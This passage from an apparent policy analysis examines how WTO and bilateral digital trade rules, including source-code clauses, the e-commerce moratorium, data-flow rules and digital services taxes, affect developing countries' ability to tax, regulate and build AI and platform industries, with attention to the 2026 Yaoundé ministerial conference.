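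IT for Change, which shares much of TWN's outlook, raises the more basic objection that technology transfer suits platform economies poorly, because a platform's advantage comes from continuing control of data. A city that obtained all of Uber's code today would have a working app but no drivers or passengers. It would therefore have almost no trip data with which to improve the service, while Uber would keep collecting data from millions of trips.

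This objection is strong for transport, shopping and delivery platforms. A government would do better to demand shared access to the platforms' data as they collect it, which is closer to what the coalitions propose. The objection is weaker for AI models, because a copy of the weights remains useful for a year or two without any data from the original developer's users.

### Source-code clauses

A government could also try to obtain technology by requiring foreign firms to hand over their source code before entering its market. Source-code clauses in trade agreements forbid this. Jones, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy*, explain that governments typically promise not to require "the transfer of, or access to" a foreign company's source code before the company can import, sell or use its software. The United States withdrew its support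 for such clauses in 2023 but included one in its March 2026 deal with Ecuador (Digital Policy Alert, *United States and Ecuador signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, 2026).

Sanya Reid Smith, a legal adviser at TWN, objects to the clauses mainly because of what they would mean for regulators. Her *Some Implications of Some Proposed Ecommerce Rules* (2018) lists 16 areas the clauses would affect. Tax inspectors may need to see the code in a shop's till, and safety officials may need to see the code in a pacemaker or insulin pump. Courts may need to know whether a breathalyser is accurate, and gambling regulators may need to know whether a machine is fair. At a TWN session in 2023, she added the examples of fatal Toyota crashes, cars that cheat on emissions tests and Amazon's possible abuse of its market power, according to an automated summary in Digital Watch's *How can trade rules shape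 the future of the digital economy?* (2023).

The car examples vary in strength. In an Oklahoma trial in 2013, experts who had studied Toyota's code under strict confidentiality testified that it could cause sudden acceleration, and the jury found the company liable. An earlier NASA review had found no electronic cause. Researchers discovered Volkswagen's excess emissions without access to code, by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment. Outside testing can reveal a problem, but code helps to show what caused it and whether the company intended it.

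Companies reply that code is easy to copy and that disclosure would help hackers. Speakers raised both points at a 2019 event, according to Digital Watch's report, *Trade norms on access to the source code*. The fear of copying has some legal basis. *Shaping Source Code Provision in DEFA* (Mahusin and Prilliadi, 2025), a paper on a planned South-East Asian digital agreement, explains that copyright protects the text of a program but not the ideas behind it, so firms rely heavily on secrecy. At the event, Reid Smith answered that WTO rules already protect intellectual property in code. According to the report, she also said that authorities can test code only if it is open to the public. If she did, she overstated her case, because inspectors can read code in a secure room without publishing it, and Malaysian investigators can already obtain it with a magistrate's warrant.

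Mahusin and Prilliadi would therefore keep the ban on forced disclosure but let regulators and courts inspect code before a product goes on sale and after something goes wrong. Some newer agreements allow much of this. The UK's agreement with Ukraine, for example, lets regulators, courts and "designated" testing bodies demand code for an inspection or investigation, provided they keep it confidential. Under the 2018 trans-Pacific trade pact (CPTPP), by contrast, a government can order a company to change its code but has no explicit right to inspect it.

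Jones and colleagues think even the Ukrainian version is too narrow for AI. It does not define the testing bodies, and it leaves out trade unions and consumer groups that may want to check a system before anyone uses it. The term "source code" is vague enough that a company might stretch it to cover training data or the interfaces auditors use to query a model. They report that the EU narrowed its AI Act to fit its trade commitments, which suggests that such commitments can constrain AI regulation. They would prefer to drop the clauses and rely on trade-secret law. They see little evidence that the clauses prevent forced disclosure, since the governments that practise it have not signed them.

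Better exceptions would answer most of Reid Smith's objections but would not help industrial policy, because an inspector who reads code in confidence cannot pass it to a local company. A small country loses little, though, by giving up the power to force companies to transfer their code. Few companies would hand it over to keep access to such a small market, and a local firm that got the code would still need engineers, chips and customers. The country may lose much more as a regulator, because it has to check foreign software whether or not it builds its own.

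## Trade rules and the freedom to tax and regulate

The digital trade rule at the centre of the WTO's 2026 disputes was the e-commerce moratorium, a 1998 promise by ministers to "continue their current practice of not imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions". No member had ever charged such duties. Members renewed the promise about every two years until it expired in March 2026. Jose explains that it was a political commitment, so no government could bring a WTO case against another merely for breaking it.

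### Signals, films and chatbots

The ministers did not define "electronic transmissions", and Bloomberg Government's *US Presses WTO to Keep the Global Internet Tariff-Free Forever* (2026) describes the wording as deliberately vague. There are three main readings. On the narrow reading, which Indonesia holds, the moratorium exempts only the signal from duty, so if someone in Jakarta pays $5 to download a foreign film, the government may charge duty on the film. The intermediate reading also exempts digitised goods, meaning films, books, music, games and software that people once bought on disks or paper. The broad reading exempts everything sent over a network, including services such as online accounting that were never sold as physical goods.

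A chatbot's answer is clearly duty-free only if the moratorium is read broadly, a reading the United States and 18 co-sponsors tried to make official in 2026. They defined an electronic transmission as one "made using any electromagnetic means", including its content. An unnamed trade expert quoted in *WTO* (Kanth, 2026) points out that this would cover both a prompt sent to ChatGPT and the reply. Burcu Kilic also linked the moratorium to AI in the title of an article that Third World Network circulated that year, *The Moratorium the AI Industry Cannot Afford to Lose*.

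Even the broad version of the moratorium would have banned only customs duties, so a government could still have regulated a chatbot or charged value-added tax on subscriptions to it. Under the WTO's services agreement, each country lists the services it promises to open to foreign suppliers, and many developing countries listed few that foreigners could sell online. Jose reports that some governments feared a broad moratorium might later count as a promise of access they had never made.

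### TWN's case against permanence

TWN published nine briefings on the March 2026 ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon. In the second, Goh argues that a permanent moratorium could cost the Global South significant revenue and "cement the dominance" of a few AI-exporting economies. Goh does not estimate the losses or explain how a duty would weaken the exporters.

A duty would do very little to help local developers compete with the makers of general-purpose models. If the cost of a given level of AI performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated, it drops by a tenth about every two weeks. A 10% duty would help a local developer only if its costs were within two weeks of the leaders'. Even a 100% duty would extend that margin to little more than three months. A duty charged as a percentage of the price would raise nothing on a free open-weight model. A duty could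 do more for a local accounting program or language course, where a small difference in price may decide the sale.

The right to charge a duty may be worth more than the revenue it raises. Kanth's March report also includes the argument that developing countries could offer to lower duties on AI services in exchange for lower tariffs on their own exports, or for joint ventures that bring in technology. This is a better reason to refuse a permanent ban on duties, though such bargaining works best for countries with large markets.

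### A duty and a tax compared

A government can also raise revenue from foreign digital products through a consumption tax, which it charges on foreign and local sellers alike. For example, a country might import $200 million of digital products a year while its own firms sell another $50 million at home.

| | 10% customs duty | 10% consumption tax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from foreign sales | $20 million | $20 million |
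| Revenue from local sales | None | $5 million |
| Total revenue | $20 million | $25 million |
| Price of a $10 foreign subscription | $11 | $11 |
| Price of a $10 local subscription | $10 | $11 |

The duty and the tax both raise money, but only the duty gives the local firm a price advantage. If buyers respond by moving $40 million of their spending from foreign to local products, the duty's revenue falls to $16 million, while the tax would still raise $25 million. The duty raises less revenue as more buyers switch to local products, so a finance minister who wants revenue and an industry minister who wants protection have conflicting goals for it.

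The duty also raises costs for local digital firms. A start-up that builds its app on a foreign AI model would pay 10% more for its main input. It could reclaim a normal value-added tax, but usually not a customs duty.

### How much money is at stake

Kanth cites an UNCTAD study by Rashmi Banga that puts developing countries' losses from the moratorium at more than $10 billion a year. Banga assumed that countries would charge the highest duties their WTO commitments allow, which in many developing countries are well above the rates they actually charge. She later estimated that the least developed countries alone could have collected $5.3 billion in duties on 49 kinds of digitised product in 2025.

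That second estimate is hard to believe. In another report, Kanth relays Banga's projection that worldwide online imports of these products would reach $365 billion in 2025. The least developed countries buy less than 2% of the world's goods imports. If they bought 2% of these products too, they would have imported $7.3 billion worth and needed an average duty of over 70% to raise $5.3 billion. As Kanth relays it, the projection is also inconsistent, because growth of 8% a year from $204 billion in 2020 gives about $300 billion in 2025, not $365 billion.

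OECD economists put the forgone revenue much lower in 2023, at about 0.1% of government revenue on average. The European Centre for International Political Economy, a free-trade think tank, calculated in 2019 that India would lose 49 times as much economic output as it gained in duties. In its model, higher prices for digital products spread to every industry that uses them, so the result depends heavily on how much those industries would cut back. More than 100 business associations, whose members would pay the duties, make a similar point about costs in the ICC's *Statement of industry support and report on a permanent WTO Moratorium* (2026).

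We can learn little about AI from any of the estimates of lost revenue. Banga's list of 49 products does not include AI services, and Kanth's report suggests that including them would multiply the potential revenue. That may be true, but a consumption tax could also be applied to those sales.

Jose defends customs duties on the grounds that many developing countries have weak tax systems and find duties easier to collect. That is true for goods in shipping containers, which must pass through a port, but a chatbot's answer doesn't pass through customs. The government would have to rely on the foreign company's own sales records, as it would for a consumption tax. A duty would also require officials to decide what the answer was worth and where it came from. If a Kenyan firm queries an American model running in an Irish data centre, for example, it is unclear whether the answer is American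 or Irish.

Indonesia has gone furthest towards solving these problems. It created a customs category for digital goods in 2018, and importers have filed declarations for them since 2023, but it set the duty at zero. In July 2025 it promised the United States that it would abolish the category.

### What happened in Yaoundé

Developing countries disagreed at the conference about the moratorium. The African, Caribbean and Pacific Group opposed making it permanent but, according to Goh's summary of the group's proposal, wanted to extend it until the next ministerial conference and give the accompanying work programme a stronger focus on development. Brazil also proposed a temporary extension, while nine Latin American countries co-sponsored the American proposal for a permanent one. India arrived opposed to any extension but signalled during the talks that it would accept two years, according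 to Dairy News Australia's *Trade talks stall amid US-India split over e-commerce*.

The United States gave up on making the moratorium permanent and asked for an extension to the end of 2030. Brazil and Türkiye insisted on the usual two years. The difference was less than three years, but it mattered because each renewal gave developing countries something to bargain with. Neither side yielded, and the moratorium expired under the deadline that ministers had set in Abu Dhabi in 2024. The US government blamed Brazil and Türkiye, while Goh blamed American strategy in the title of TWN's last briefing.

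Kanth (2026) reported in *Trade* that Türkiye accepted the longer extension in May, leaving Brazil as the only opponent. The United States and 18 other members then launched their own pact. From 8 May they promised not to charge one another duties on electronic transmissions and adopted the broad definition. By September the pact had 25 signatories, including the European Union and TWN's home country, Malaysia, Kanth reported. Brazil did not oppose all digital trade agreements. President Lula promulgated one with Brazil's Mercosur neighbours in August, according to Macia (2026) in *Lula promulga acordo digital com o Mercosul após barrar proposta dos EUA*.

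The WTO's General Council took no decision on the moratorium in October, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*, and members had not revived it by early December 2026. With no worldwide commitment now in force, countries such as India and Kenya can charge duties on downloads unless they have promised not to in a smaller agreement.

### The Agreement on Electronic Commerce

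In Yaoundé on 28 March, a larger group of 67 WTO members agreed to bring a wider set of rules, the Agreement on Electronic Commerce, into force among themselves. They were among about 90 members that had negotiated it for years, including the United States, which has stayed out of the agreement. The 67 need 45 ratifications and are aiming for mid-2027, according to the WTO's *Members discuss preparations to bring E-Commerce Agreement into force by mid-2027*. Ziegler (2026), in *WTO*, notes that Switzerland, one of the supporters, is consulting the public until 28 January 2027.

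Most of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce is uncontroversial. DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026), a joint release by Australia, Japan and Singapore, lists legal recognition for electronic signatures and invoices, paperless customs forms, and protection against fraud and spam. The agreement also bans customs duties on electronic transmissions between its parties, which may review the ban after five years.

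TWN's main objection is procedural. Opponents have twice used the consensus rule to keep the agreement out of the WTO rulebook. The participants went ahead through "interim arrangements", and WTO Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala agreed to act as depositary, the official who receives and records ratifications. In the title of an article that TWN circulated in May, Kinda Mohamadieh asked whether this was an "unravelling of the WTO's institutional sanctity". Kanth calls the depositary role an apparent violation of the WTO's founding treaty and also reports India's complaint about a budget of 1 million Swiss francs for servicing the agreement.

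Okonjo-Iweala replied that the role was consistent with international law and WTO practice, and that the agreement used few staff resources. The European Union defended her in October. But the United States joined India and Pakistan in objecting that the head of the WTO has no authority to act for an agreement outside its rules. Pakistan did not object to the agreement's contents, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026).

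The objection is strong against using WTO money and staff without members' consent, but weak against the agreement itself. The consensus rule doesn't stop 67 governments from making promises to one another. Countries that stay out keep their right to charge duties. They may still come under pressure to join, and a small country has less influence over rules that others have already written.

The supporters also include several poor countries. In the joint release, ministers and officials from The Gambia, Laos and Mauritius praise the agreement as a way for small economies to take part in digital trade. The three convening governments say it could raise world GDP by $8.7 trillion by 2040, an estimate that assumes every WTO member joins.

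### Data that crosses borders

Rules on cross-border data flows stop governments from blocking data transfers abroad, and related rules stop them from requiring companies to store data domestically. TWN's allies treat data as the raw material of digital industry, so these rules threaten their programme more than a ban on duties does. DFAT's factsheet on the Agreement on Electronic Commerce lists no such rule, though it says the parties may return to subjects they left out.

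The trans-Pacific trade pact contains an exception that lets governments restrict data transfers for a legitimate public purpose, if they restrict no more than that purpose requires. A health ministry would have a reasonable defence for keeping hospital records in the country to protect patients, but a poor one if its aim was to win customers for local cloud companies. The second case directly supports TWN's fourth premise.

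It is less clear how much a country gains from such a measure. Since 2018 India's central bank has required companies to store data on Indian payments in India. Visa and Mastercard stayed in the market by moving the data to servers there. The rule gave Indian regulators better access to the records, but the two American companies still run their own networks.

### What the United States asks for in return

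The United States has obtained broader digital commitments through bilateral deals than through the WTO. Jose cites a Digital Policy Alert analysis of recent US tariff deals with nine partners, which found that the United States sought commitments on subjects including data flows, customs duties and digital services taxes. According to the analysis, it did this by threatening higher tariffs on other goods, without opening its own market in return. Jose warns that some of the deals may lack the public policy exceptions found in ordinary trade agreements.

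A digital services tax is a charge on the revenue that large digital companies earn in a country, whether or not they report a profit there. In October 2025 Malaysia signed a trade agreement in which it promised the United States not to impose digital services taxes "that discriminate against U.S. companies in law or in fact". The Malaysian government maintains that it keeps its taxing powers because the clause forbids only discriminatory taxes.

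That is right about the ordinary service tax that Malaysia already charges on digital services from foreign and local providers, but less certain for a tax aimed at the biggest platforms. France's digital services tax, for example, applies to companies of any nationality, but only those with at least €750 million in worldwide digital revenue. Most of those companies are American, and US trade officials concluded in 2019 that the tax discriminated against them. They could use the words "in fact" to make the same argument against Malaysia. The clause therefore leaves Malaysia free to tax digital consumption but makes it risky to single out the dominant firms, which many supporters of digital services taxes want to do.

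Brazil has made no such promise and may face US tariffs as a result. In November 2026 the United States proposed a 10% tariff on Brazilian jets and higher duties on sugar. The Brazilian government says the real targets include its rules for big technology companies and Pix, the central bank's instant-payment system (Silva Santos, 2026, *Brazil Sees Big Tech Motive in US Jet Tariff*). Pix is public digital infrastructure of the kind TWN recommends, and no WTO rule forbids it. If Brazil is right about the motive, the threat to its aircraft and sugar exports constrains its digital policy more than the moratorium ever did. The WTO offers little quick protection. The same month, the United States blocked Brazil's request for a panel to rule on earlier American tariffs.
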